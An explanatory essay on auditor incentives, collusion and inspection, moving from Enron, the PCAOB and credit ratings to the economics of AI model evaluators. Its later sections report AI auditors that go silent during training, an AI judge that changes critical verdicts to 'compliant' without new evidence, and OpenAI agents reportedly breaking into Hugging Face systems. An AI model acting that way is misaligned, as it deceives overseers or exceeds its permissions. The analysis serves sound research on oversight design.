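In the model, a dismissal need not make shareholders suspicious, because the auditor also has other duties, such as detecting theft by employees, and sometimes fails at them. Shareholders can't see whether it has. If they expect all auditors to stay silent about bad projects, they take a dismissal as a sign that the auditor failed at one of these other duties. An auditor with only soft information cannot prove otherwise. Hard evidence, however, would end the project even if the manager dismissed the auditor that found it.

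Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $200,000 a year from a client and expects to keep it for ten more years. Ignoring interest, losing the client over an honest adverse report costs the auditor $2 million. If hiding the problem carries a 20% chance of a court fine, the fine has to exceed $10 million to make honesty more profitable. A bonus of just over $2 million for the adverse report would also work, but shareholders would have to pay it on top of an already generous fee. The threat of a fine costs them nothing extra as long as the auditor still earns more than it could elsewhere. This is why Acemoglu finds that a flat fee and legal liability can be better than a bonus. In some cases shareholders do best to tolerate collusion and lose some information.

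In a related paper, *Auditor Independence, Incomplete Contracts and the Role of Legal Liability*, Acemoglu and Miles Gietzmann treat liability as a commitment, because an auditor that will suffer for a false report can credibly promise shareholders that it won't collude.

The two models also differ on the effect of a generous fee. In Ortner and Chassang's model, a high wage discourages lying because outsiders take it away when they catch the monitor, whereas in Acemoglu's, the manager takes it away after an honest report, so a more profitable contract makes silence more attractive. Competition between auditors reduces collusion by lowering the profit they could lose. Giving auditors additional duties makes collusion easier because the manager has more excuses to dismiss them.

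Acemoglu does not discuss rotation, but his model suggests how it would work. If the law made the audit firm leave after five years, an auditor that found the problem with four years left would stand to lose $800,000 by reporting it. A fine just over $4 million would then be enough to make it report. In its last year, the auditor would have no future income from the client to protect. Replacing only the partner in charge would do much less, because the audit firm would keep the client and the profit.

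The auditor's choice can also depend on what its replacement would likely do. If shareholders wait for a new auditor's report before deciding, dismissing an honest auditor is pointless unless the next one will stay silent. Acemoglu finds two stable outcomes in this case, one in which every auditor colludes and one in which none does.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron until its collapse in 2001, is the best-known case of an auditor with a valuable client. Andersen was then one of the world's five largest audit firms. In 2000 it earned $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work for the company. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep such a risky client, and the firm kept it. According to an internal record of the meeting, the fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year.

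Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, had objected to some of Enron's accounting. Enron complained about him, and in March Andersen took him off its work for the company. That November Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits since 1997 by nearly $600 million, and in December it filed for bankruptcy.

Andersen's staff destroyed large numbers of Enron documents, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002. Andersen, which had once employed about 85,000 people, stopped auditing listed companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

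Enron did not need to bribe Andersen, because it could withdraw a large future income and had already shown that it could get a critic removed. This is close to Acemoglu's second model. Consulting roughly doubled the income Andersen would lose if Enron left. Yet the $52 million was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so Andersen would have complied with a rule limiting each client to 10% or 15% of a firm's fees, even though the Houston office and the partner in charge depended on Enron far more than the firm as a whole did.

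### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which changed several parts of the relationship between listed companies and their auditors:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | Auditors could sell many services to audit clients | The act bans bookkeeping, design of financial systems, internal audit and several other services for audit clients |
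| Choice of auditor | Management often had the main say | A committee of independent directors hires, pays and oversees the auditor |
| Partner in charge | Normally left after at most seven years and could return after two | Leaves after five years and can return after five |
| Jobs at the client | No general waiting period | An audit firm must give up a client if someone from its audit team takes a top finance job there within a year |
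| Oversight | Audit firms reviewed one another | The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects them and publishes reports |

In terms of Acemoglu's model, the consulting ban lowers the income an auditor can lose, and the audit committee takes the power to dismiss auditors away from the managers whose accounts they check. But the company still pays the auditor, and POGO's *Accounting's Big Lie*, a report by an American watchdog group, argues that auditors therefore still have a powerful motive to keep their clients happy.

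The PCAOB, by contrast, gets its funding from a compulsory charge on listed companies and brokers, so it doesn't depend on fees negotiated with the auditors it inspects. It inspects audit firms with 100 or more listed clients every year and other firms at least once every three years. Inspectors select some of a firm's audits and check whether the auditor gathered enough evidence for its opinion.

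### Whether inspection improved audits

The PCAOB is supposed to inspect every auditor of a US-listed company, but some foreign governments barred its inspectors. Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors it could inspect with those it could not. The auditors open to inspection more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls and warned that a client might not survive, and their clients showed less sign of manipulating profits. Countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways, but this comparison isolates the effect of inspection better than comparing American audits before and after 2002, when many rules changed together.

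Daniel Aobdia found that auditors worked longer on uninspected audits after inspectors criticised another audit by the same office or partner, according to Kellogg Insight's *Audit Regulations Meant to Curb Accounting Scandals Are Working, Mostly*. He also found that after a clean inspection, audit quality fell the next year and hours fell the year after that. Passing an inspection makes another inspection of the same audit less likely the following year, so auditors may feel safe doing less. Rahman's contract avoids this by keeping the chance of a test independent of past success.

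Results for smaller firms are less encouraging. Blankley, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *A note on the effect of PCAOB inspections on the audit quality*, found that small firms did not correct the staffing problems behind their earlier deficiencies, though they raised their fees more than firms without deficiencies did. *The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection* reports better audits and higher fees at firms that the PCAOB inspects every year than at those it inspects every three years. But the firms inspected every year are those with over a hundred listed clients, so other differences between larger and smaller firms may partly explain this result.

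PCAOB inspection findings do seem to carry some information. In *PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality*, Zhang and Gunny found that, among audit firms on the three-year inspection cycle, clients of those whose reports identified serious deficiencies were more likely to correct their accounts later. It is less clear whether a bad report harms the auditor. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* cites evidence that auditors do not lose much business after one, and that many regard the findings as differences of professional judgement. The PCAOB also doesn't choose audits at random, so a deficiency rate may not represent a firm's work as a whole.

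The audit profession's trade body, the Center for Audit Quality, stresses that a deficiency seldom means the accounts were wrong. NACD, an association of company directors, reports that the PCAOB found deficiencies in 1,451 (31%) of the 4,668 audits it inspected at the largest firms between 2009 and 2022. Only 37 of the 4,668 led to a major correction of the accounts. This low rate does not show that the deficiencies are harmless, because an auditor that collects too little evidence will still be right most of the time if most companies' accounts are sound.

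### Better audits or softer inspectors

In August 2026 the PCAOB published remarkably good results for the four largest firms:

| Year of inspection | Deficient audits, all four firms | Deficient audits, Ernst & Young |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 26% | 37% |
| 2024 | 20% | 28% |
| 2025 | 8% | 5% |

George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, doubts that audits improved this much. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), he estimates 1 in 14,000 odds that the four firms' rate fell from 20% to 8% by chance. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have been 14% to 17%.

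Meanwhile the SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of its board members and cut its budget and staff. An audit firm has 30 days after receiving a draft of its inspection report to ask the board for changes, and the law keeps these requests secret. Kramer thinks the most likely explanation for the unusual spread of dates on the four reports is that the board or the SEC intervened, perhaps to remove findings. He also notes that the PCAOB's chair, the chair's chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work at Ernst & Young, and that neither body has said whether they recused themselves from decisions about the firm.

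Kramer concedes that his explanation is speculative. The fall alone cannot show which explanation is right, as with the counts of reported violations that Ortner and Chassang discuss. The PCAOB could reduce this uncertainty by publishing how many findings its board removed after a firm objected, though current secrecy rules may prevent it. An inspector paid by someone other than the firms it inspects can still come under pressure from whoever appoints its board and sets its budget.

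### Whether changing partners helps

The most detailed study of partner rotation found almost no effect on audit quality. In *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017) used confidential PCAOB data on 3,333 clients of six large audit firms from 2008 to 2014. The data included 3,852 partner changes, 62% of them because the partner had reached the five-year limit. They checked whether audits got worse as partners stayed longer, or better when a new one arrived. Their measures included later corrections to the accounts, inspection findings, and accruals (the part of reported profit that doesn't come from cash received or paid, which managers can adjust more easily).

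On average they found no decline in audit quality over a partner's five years and little evidence that a new partner improved it, except that clients announced more corrections in the two years after a change. The tests could have detected a yearly change in accruals as small as 0.07% of a client's assets, so a lack of data is unlikely to explain the null result. Earlier studies, which were often smaller, had found that rotation improved audits, made them worse or left them unchanged.

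This does not show that an auditor can safely stay indefinitely, because every partner in the study faced the same five-year limit, which Gipper and colleagues suggest may be short enough to prevent a decline. The study also provides little evidence about rotating whole firms. Clients changed audit firms in only 2.3% of the yearly observations, or about once every 40 years for a typical client. When a partner changed, the firm therefore usually kept the client, along with the long relationship and the income that sustain collusion in Acemoglu's model.

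Rotation also had drawbacks. New partners and their teams worked longer hours in the first year while fees fell, and audit firms sometimes had the next partner shadow the old one. When a client changed firms, which was rare, inspectors were more likely to find fault with the first year's audit, perhaps because the new auditor didn't yet know the business.

### When bond issuers began to pay for ratings

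Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Until the 1970s, investors paid for the ratings of the two main American agencies. Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. Researchers can therefore compare how the two agencies rated the same bonds during the four years when issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P.

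Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it rated the same bond higher than S&P did. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, which lowered the interest rate on a bond by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved its issuer about $51,000 a year. A general improvement in the bonds cannot easily explain why the difference disappeared, because it should have raised Moody's ratings too.

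S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating. Jiang and colleagues conclude that paying for the rating gave issuers bargaining power.

*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examines the same change and reaches a more favourable conclusion. Once issuers paid, the agencies became more accurate and timely predictors of default than agencies that investors paid, and their more optimistic ratings predicted higher profits. One explanation is that a company shares more confidential information with an agency it hires. The two studies are partly compatible, because better information could make ratings more useful overall even if some large customers got lenient treatment. An AI company might likewise open its systems more readily to an evaluator it had hired, and outsiders would have to weigh the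 extra access against the bias.

Long relationships between rating agencies and the companies they rate seem less beneficial. In *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, Mählmann (2011) found that companies with longer ties to an agency had better ratings than otherwise similar companies but did not default less often. This ratings advantage was larger for companies with more reason to pressure the agency or manipulate the information they supplied. Investors apparently noticed, since they paid less for these companies' bonds.

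Changing who pays a monitor helps only if the new payer wants accurate reports. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, a rating agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds offering higher yields. Some investors also gained from generous ratings, because regulations let them hold less capital against higher-rated bonds. The same problem could arise with an AI evaluator paid by investors who want a model released on time, or by a government department that wants to use the model.

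### Awards for people inside the deal

Felli and Hortala-Vallve propose rewarding the party that exposes a corrupt deal. The SEC's whistleblower programme, which Congress created in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, already offers similar rewards. If a person's original information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, the SEC pays that person 10% to 30% of the money collected. By September 2024 it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people. The largest award, in 2023, was $279 million.

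Suppose a company pays an auditor $5 million for a clean report, and exposing the deal would bring sanctions of $100 million. Anyone who could prove it might collect between $10 million and $30 million. The company would have to worry that the deal would be reported by the auditor it paid, the bookkeeper who recorded the payment, or the junior auditor whose findings were dropped. If the bookkeeper thought a tip had only a one in ten chance of earning $20 million, it would still be worth $2 million on average, before counting the damage to the bookkeeper's career.

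In practice, the whistleblower award programme relies mostly on people other than auditors. An auditor who learns of a client's violation during a legally required audit generally can't claim an award. Auditors already have a legal duty to report illegal acts, and Congress did not want to pay them for doing so. They can, however, claim an award for exposing misconduct by their own audit firm, which makes it riskier for a partner to suppress a colleague's finding.

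The best-known evidence that rewards encourage insiders to report fraud predates the programme. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees brought 41% of the cases in health care to light but only 14% in other industries. The government buys much of America's health care, and an older law pays people who expose fraud against the government. Health care may differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. A reward may also need to be large because employees who report fraud can suffer for it at work. Of those whose names were known, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their duties significantly changed.

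British financial regulators examined the American system of rewarding whistleblowers in 2014 and decided against copying it. They found no evidence that rewards increased the number or quality of reports, and noted that only a few whistleblowers would receive one. The volume of tips is also a problem. In its 2024 financial year the SEC received about 25,000, more than half from two people, and made awards to 47 people. Because the award grows with the sanction, an insider may be tempted to let a fraud grow before reporting it, though the SEC can reduce the award for unreasonable delay. False accusations are less of a danger than they would be if each adverse report earned a bounty, because the SEC pays only after establishing a violation and collecting the money.

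Tacit collusion like that in Acemoglu's model involves no deal that an insider could report. But the insider may still have evidence of the misconduct that the auditor ignored, and would earn the same award if that misconduct led to sanctions.

### AI auditors with little to lose

A lawsuit can take only what an evaluator owns. In the earlier example, the fine had to exceed $10 million to outweigh ten years of profit. If a small AI evaluator has $1 million in assets, a 20% chance of losing everything costs it $200,000 on average, which is one year's profit from the client. Liability would then fail to keep it honest if an honest report put more than a year's profit at risk. Even Andersen could pay little by the end. Enron's investors recovered about $7.2 billion, mostly from banks, with only about 1% coming from Andersen's American firm.

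Liability insurance would make more money available to victims, but the insurer would bear most of the loss. The evaluator would therefore have less to fear, unless its premium or its ability to get insurance depended on careful work. Outsiders could also hold back part of each fee for several years and cancel that part if a serious omission was discovered. With a $300,000 fee, the penalty would still be small compared with the jobs or contracts an AI company can offer.

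It may be more effective to make the company liable, because it has far more to lose. A study by Hyun Jong Park and colleagues, summarised in Fox School of Business' *Relative Liability Exposure for Negligence and Financial Reporting Quality*, looked at American states that shifted legal risk from auditors to their clients. The clients responded by paying higher audit fees and had to correct their accounts less often. The effect on an AI company would depend on whether anyone could trace a harm to its model. False accounts are often discovered when a company runs out of money, whereas an AI model might help with a crime without leaving evidence that it did.

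The company's power to dismiss the evaluator can be removed even if the evaluator has no assets. One way is to give that power to a committee of independent directors. This would be weaker for AI safety than for accounts, because directors represent shareholders, who may profit from a risky release. A regulator that appointed evaluators for a fixed term would have less of this conflict. The company would also have to be prevented from cutting off evaluators' access or giving consulting work to the ones it liked.

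Inspectors could read an evaluator's test logs much as the PCAOB reads an auditor's files. They could check whether the evaluator ran the tests it described and whether its conclusions followed, even if no flaw surfaced. With only three evaluations a year, though, a published deficiency rate would mean little, and inspectors would do better to review every report. Aobdia's results also suggest that inspectors should not reward a clean inspection with a long delay before the next one.

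Whistleblower awards do not depend on the evaluator's wealth either, but because they are a share of the fine, they are large only if the fine is large. If the biggest fine for concealing a dangerous flaw were $1 million, a 30% award would be $300,000, which a company could easily outbid. The SEC's programme might cover reports that an AI company lied to investors about its safeguards. But hiding a danger from the public does not in itself violate securities law, so rewarding insiders for exposing it would take a separate law with substantial fines.

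## Models of AI auditing: paying for catches or penalising misses

Tirole's reward pays a monitor for what it finds, whereas a lawsuit punishes an auditor for what it missed. In 1974, Gary Becker and George Stigler described both ways of motivating the police and favoured rewarding success. *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime* (2021) models both and finds that theft is lowest when the authorities balance the two. For AI auditors, the better choice depends largely on whether a company can see how good its auditor is before deciding how careful to be.

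### The inspection game

In the inspection game, a firm decides whether to break a rule while an auditor decides whether to inspect, and neither sees the other's choice. Suppose an inspection costs the auditor 10 and always reveals any violation, and the auditor earns 50 for each violation it catches. The firm gains 30 by breaking the rule but pays a fine of 100 if the auditor catches it.

If the firm always obeyed, the auditor would stop inspecting, and the firm would then start breaking the rule. If the firm always broke the rule, the auditor would always inspect, and the firm would stop. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random. The auditor is willing to inspect on some days and rest on others only if an inspection earns exactly what it costs:

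violation rate × 50 = 10.

The firm therefore breaks the rule 20% of the time. The auditor inspects 30% of the time, because at that rate the firm's expected fine equals its gain from breaking the rule. The auditor breaks even on average, since five inspections cost 50 and one in five earns 50.

| Change | Violation rate | Inspection rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 30% |
| The fine on the firm doubles to 200 | 20% | 15% |
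| The reward for a catch doubles to 100 | 10% | 30% |
| The cost of an inspection halves to 5 | 10% | 30% |
| The auditor loses 10 for inspecting an innocent firm | 33% | 30% |

A larger fine makes the auditor inspect less and leaves the violation rate unchanged, because the fine does not enter the auditor's calculation. Tsebelis (1990) applied this argument to criminals and the police in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, but *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* calls the result misleading for tax evasion because the two sides' payoffs are not independent. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) uses an evolutionary model to argue that the paradox disappears in finite populations.

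The result also holds only if the auditor is free to inspect less. If the law fixed the inspection rate at 20%, a fine of 100 would cost a guilty firm 20 on average, less than its gain of 30, but a fine of 200 would cost it 40 and deter it. A legal duty to test every new AI model would therefore make large fines more useful, provided the tests were thorough.

In this game, penalising misses motivates the auditor just as well as paying for catches. If the auditor lost 50 for each violation it missed instead of earning 50 for each one it caught, the firm would still break the rule 20% of the time. The auditor would lose 10 on average whether it inspected or not, so it would need a regular fee of at least 10 to take the job.

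If the auditor instead commits first and the firm can see its choice, Andreozzi (2004), in *Rewarding policemen increases crime*, finds that stronger incentives to enforce the law increase the number of violations.

### A market for AI auditors

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Both eyes open*, model AI auditors whose quality is visible to the companies they audit. A government requires each of 50 AI companies to work with one of 50 auditors, and each auditor decides whether to invest in good tools and staff. A high-quality auditor catches 60% of unsafe companies and a low-quality one catches none. Investing in quality lowers an auditor's profit by 1. The government cannot tell the two kinds apart, so a flat subsidy would give auditors no reason to invest.

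The companies race each other to bring a new AI capability to market. In the main example, a company that skips safety precautions works 1.5 times as fast but has a 60% chance of a disaster that makes it lose the prize. If its auditor catches it, it has to slow to half the speed of a safe company. Each company sees how good its auditor is and can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only under a high-quality auditor.

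Audits are most useful in what Bova and colleagues call the dilemma zone, where companies skip precautions even though they would do better as a group if they were all careful. With the speed advantage of 1.5, their formulas put this zone at disaster risks between about 33% and 78%. At higher risks, companies are careful without an audit, and at lower risks, skipping precautions is worthwhile in the model.

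The government can pay auditors in two ways. "Adversarial incentives" pay a bonus for each unsafe company the auditor catches. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, an earlier version, called these "bounty incentives". "Vigilant incentives" pay every auditor regularly, but the government takes the money back if it discovers that the auditor missed an unsafe company. With a payment of 1.2 under either scheme, an auditor's profit is:

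| What companies do | Paid for catches, high quality | Paid for catches, low quality | Regular pay, high quality | Regular pay, low quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a high-quality auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row shows why paying for catches fails. An auditor that buys good tools deters its company from misbehaving, so it has nothing to catch and cannot recover the cost. A larger bonus does not help, because the auditor never earns it. With regular pay, the same auditor keeps its payment because the company behaves, while a low-quality auditor loses its payment because the company misbehaves. Investing is worthwhile as long as the payment exceeds the cost of quality, which is 1.

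Bova and colleagues then calculate what happens over time if auditors and companies occasionally try something new and imitate whoever is doing better. When the government pays for catches, auditors end up not investing, and companies behave as if nobody audited them. With regular pay, many auditors in the dilemma zone invest and fewer companies are unsafe.

Regular pay does not fix the market immediately. If every company is unsafe whatever its auditor does, a good auditor loses money, because it has only a 36% chance of catching both companies in a race and keeping its pay. But as long as all auditors are weak, a company that is always unsafe behaves like one that would be safe under a good auditor. Companies can therefore drift to the second strategy without losing anything, and once enough of them have, investing in quality becomes profitable for auditors. Drift can also reverse this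 progress. If companies become safe whatever their auditor does, a weak auditor earns 1.2 and a good one only 0.2, so auditors cut back and unsafe companies can return.

### How far the result carries

The case against paying for catches is weaker if companies cannot see how good their auditor is. Their situation would then resemble the inspection game, where paying for catches and penalising misses give the auditor the same incentive to look. An AI company could probably learn whom its evaluator employs and how much computing power the evaluator uses, but it may not know which tests the evaluator will run.

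The model also assumes that a company is unsafe only by choice. If careful companies also release flawed models, even a very good auditor has something to find. With the earlier figures (a 20% chance of a serious hole, an 80% chance of finding it and $100,000 of extra testing), a bonus of $625,000 per hole would cover the cost. If the audits led companies to fix most holes beforehand, cutting the chance of a hole to 2%, the bonus would have to be $6.25 million.

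Bug bounties, which technology companies pay to people who report security flaws, show that paying for findings can work. Bova and colleagues argue that these programmes differ from audits because the company itself offers the money and is seldom penalised for the flaws found. They warn that if a regulator punished companies directly for flaws found through a bug bounty, the programme could fail in the same way as the adversarial incentives in their model.

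They also report that the auditing market collapses if the government pays even 20% of its budget as bonuses for catches, although it survives at 10%. This may be because the budget is only 1.2, so spending 20% on bonuses leaves a regular payment of 0.96, which no longer covers the cost of quality. A government with a larger budget could perhaps afford both an adequate regular payment and a bonus.

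Regular pay may work less well for the most advanced AI, which few companies develop. In the model, regular pay has a weaker effect with 10 AI companies than with 50. Reducing the number of auditors to 10 changes nothing, but auditors in the model do not compete for clients, and Bova and colleagues expect that a small number would matter if they did.

The main drawback of the scheme is overregulation, where auditors slow companies down when the risk is low. For illustration, Bova and colleagues suppose that language models carry a disaster risk of around 50% and that skipping precautions makes development about four times as fast. These values fall mostly outside the dilemma zone, so audits would mainly cause needless delay. But the calculation includes only the companies' own gains and losses. If a disaster also did large harm to other people, more auditing would be justified.

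### Who discovers the miss

Withholding pay for a miss requires someone to discover it. In the model, the government discovers every miss. Otherwise, a payment of 1.2 would motivate auditors only if the government found at least 83% of misses. For an evaluator that earns $300,000 and can save $100,000 by testing superficially, the government would have to find at least a third, assuming the company is certain to be unsafe under a weak evaluator. If the government found only 5%, the evaluator would need to have $2 million at stake.

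Bova and colleagues rely on the government to monitor AI incidents and to understand the newest systems well enough to judge the auditors. They acknowledge that if auditing works, incidents will be rare, which makes it hard to tell good auditors from bad ones. A government that waits for incidents also learns about a miss only after the harm. Back-checks and planted flaws could expose misses earlier, but the government would need its own skilled and honest testing team.

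Careful auditors also miss things. In the earlier example, a careful evaluator misses a hole in 4% of evaluations and an idle evaluator does so in 20%. Even if the government discovered every miss, the penalty would have to be $625,000 to make careful testing worthwhile, and the careful evaluator would pay an average of $25,000 per evaluation. Bova and colleagues find that an extra fine on negligent auditors can eliminate low-quality auditing for all but the lowest risks, but they warn that nobody may want the job if the fine often falls on good auditors.

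### What collusion does to the model

Bova and colleagues do not model collusion, and vigilant incentives offer little protection against it. Regular pay of $300,000 and a one in three chance of discovery are just enough to make an evaluator do $100,000 of extra testing, but far too little to stop a company facing a $2 billion delay from buying off the evaluator.

Bribes could even make high-quality auditing profitable without making anyone safer. A well-equipped auditor could find a problem, take a bribe to stay silent and write a clean report, whereas a weak auditor would find nothing worth bribing it to hide. Outsiders would see good tools, skilled staff and few findings, just as they would if the auditor had deterred unsafe behaviour.

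Bova and colleagues concede that a company may reward auditors more than the government does, and that auditing under those conditions may be worse than none because it hides the need for action. They argue that even a powerful company would struggle to collude with many auditors whose responsibilities overlapped, but the AI industry does not yet have many auditors. A bonus for hard evidence, on top of adequate regular pay, would address bribery more directly, though it would have to be as large as Tirole's model requires.

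### Why a low count of findings is hard to read

In *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, Buechel and Muehlheusser (2014) analyse what outsiders can learn from the number of offenders a monitor catches. Suppose the fine for breaking a rule is 100, and companies' gains from breaking it are spread evenly from 0 to 100. A company breaks the rule if its gain exceeds the fine multiplied by its chance of being caught.

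| Chance that the monitor catches an offender | Companies that break the rule | Companies the monitor catches |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 16% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 80% | 20% | 16% |

A monitor that catches 20% of offenders and one that catches 80% both report violations at 16% of companies, although 80% of companies break the rule under the first and 20% under the second. If outsiders pay according to the number of reported violations, the monitor will choose the 20% rate because it takes less work. No payment based on that number alone can make the monitor catch more than half of offenders, so at least half of companies break the rule. Doubling the fine to 200 deters more companies at any given catch rate, but it also lowers the highest catch rate outsiders can obtain from 50% to 25%, so half of companies still break the rule in this example.

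When two levels of strictness would produce the same number of catches, a monitor that cares strongly about preventing violations instead chooses the stricter one. A bounty for catches makes it less strict, because easing off leaves more offenders to catch. In one numerical version of the model, such a monitor catches 75% of offenders without a bounty and 55% with a large one. Outsiders who introduced the bounty would see the number of catches rise and might think it was working.

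The same ambiguity would affect a published count of the flaws an AI evaluator has found. Outsiders can interpret the count only if they know what share of existing flaws the evaluator finds. They could estimate that share from how many planted flaws it finds. If, over many evaluations, an evaluator found 80% of the planted flaws and reported real ones in 16% of models, about 20% of models probably had one.

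### Training an AI model to audit another

AI developers increasingly use one model to check another's work, and they can set the checker's rewards directly. These rewards are scores, not money, and they make a behaviour more or less likely as training proceeds. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats this arrangement as an inspection game and tests it on programming problems.

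The researchers trained two copies of a small language model, one as a solver and the other as an auditor. The solver either wrote a program or declined to answer. The auditor then read the program and either wrote a test meant to expose an error or stayed silent. Benchmark tests established whether the program was correct. A controller switched among eight sets of rewards according to how well the pair performed on separate problems, whereas most earlier work keeps the rewards fixed. The researchers compared this switching method with fixed rewards and with training the solver alone.

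| Training | Wrong answers as a share of all attempts and refusals |
|---|---|
| None | 61.9% |
| Solver alone | 62.2% |
| Solver and auditor, simple fixed rewards | 60.8% |
| Solver and auditor, detailed fixed rewards | 59.8% |
| Solver and auditor, changing rewards | 28.6% |

Under the detailed fixed rewards, the auditor stayed silent 99.7% of the time midway through training. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to correct programs becoming more common, which removed the auditor's reason to look for errors, as the inspection game would predict. That explanation may be incomplete, because about 60% of the solver's answers to the separate problems were still wrong at the end of training. The auditor may also have found it too hard to write a test that exposes a real error, so that trying wasn't worth the risk of a false alarm.

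Most of the improvement under changing rewards seems to come from the solver. The researchers scored each pair on a scale where a correct answer is worth 1 and an unnoticed error −1. A fully trained solver with an untrained auditor scored 0.18, an untrained solver with a fully trained auditor scored 0.09, and a pair with both fully trained scored 0.21. The solver had largely learned to decline problems it would get wrong. When the researchers forced it to answer the problems it had declined, it failed 86% of the time, compared with 58% on all problems.

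On a different set of programming problems, the solver gave wrong answers to 57%, compared with 84% for the version trained with simple fixed rewards. But it solved fewer problems and scored lower overall, because it so often declined to answer. The researchers trained each version only once, and programs are unusually easy to check. The experiment therefore supports adjusting rewards when an auditor stops looking, but provides little evidence about how to pay evaluators whose judgements nobody can verify.

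For such judgements, Agarwal and colleagues have proposed, but not yet tested, hidden random review. A more expensive judge, such as a person, reviews every answer the auditor flags and a random share of the rest. The draw takes place after the auditor has decided, and neither the auditor nor the solver sees it. If the review exposes a miss, both models lose reward, so the auditor can no longer stay silent without risk.

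Suppose the auditor flags 200 of 1,000 answers and the judge also reviews a random 10% of the other 800. If 8 of those 80 answers are wrong, the auditor has probably missed about 80 errors in all. Random review will expose some errors, but it may not deter the solver. If the auditor never flags anything and the judge is always right, deterrence requires a penalty more than ten times what the solver gains from a wrong answer. The judge can also make mistakes, and its accuracy may differ between the answers it reviews and the rest.

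An AI auditor can also change its verdict without being rewarded for it. In Strange Loop Canon's informal test, *Who Audits the Auditors?*, one AI model made a borderline decision, a second judged whether the decision complied with a policy, and the first could then reply. In one case in eight, the auditor changed a critical verdict to "compliant" although the reply contained no new evidence. Reminding the auditor to stay independent lowered this rate to 4%. When the first model could not reply, the auditor wrongly approved none of 25 cases, too few to show that the true rate is zero. Outsiders could guard against such changes by recording the auditor's verdict before the other model replies and requiring the auditor to name the new evidence behind any change.

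## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to take in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access to its internal systems. OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models before release since GPT-4, but embedded evaluators can also study how a company trains and monitors its models. At least one of them, METR, takes no fee, so these arrangements show what a company can offer or withhold besides money. The main critics object to the terms of the arrangements but do not accuse any evaluator of softening a report.

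The arrangements followed a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI let researchers from two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the attack. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 12 September that his company would do the same, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He promised the evaluators "employee-like access".

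The Hugging Face investigation had already shown that limiting investigators' time can weaken an investigation, even if the company hides nothing. The three investigators at first had only two days on site, and later visits brought the total to six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) The investigators had so much material to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers.

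### METR's funding and its need for access

METR's donors include individuals, foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts, and the British government's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to help the European AI Office assess the risk of losing control of AI systems. METR takes no compensation for its evaluations and risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens. Its conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where possible and disclosing the rest in its reports.

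An evaluator that refuses a company's fees has one less reason to please it, but donors can have preferences too. A nonprofit whose supporters fear an AI catastrophe might raise money more easily after an alarming report than a reassuring one. That would give it a reason to exaggerate problems, the opposite of the bias that company money creates.

METR relies on developers' cooperation for most of its evaluations. Of the 15 reports it lists between March 2023 and September 2026, 12 came from partnerships with developers. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download. If OpenAI and Anthropic stopped cooperating, METR could still test their models after release, but it could no longer examine unreleased models or how the companies use AI internally.

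Evaluators given access must also keep it secret. METR (2026) describes using code names, such as "playful-panda", for models that are not yet public, even between colleagues who both know which model they mean. For each evaluation, METR makes a separate copy of its software that only the people working on that evaluation can open. Companies would be unlikely to share their secrets without such precautions. But the precautions also make it harder for outsiders to know that an evaluation is under way, so they might not notice if a company ended it early or kept the result private.

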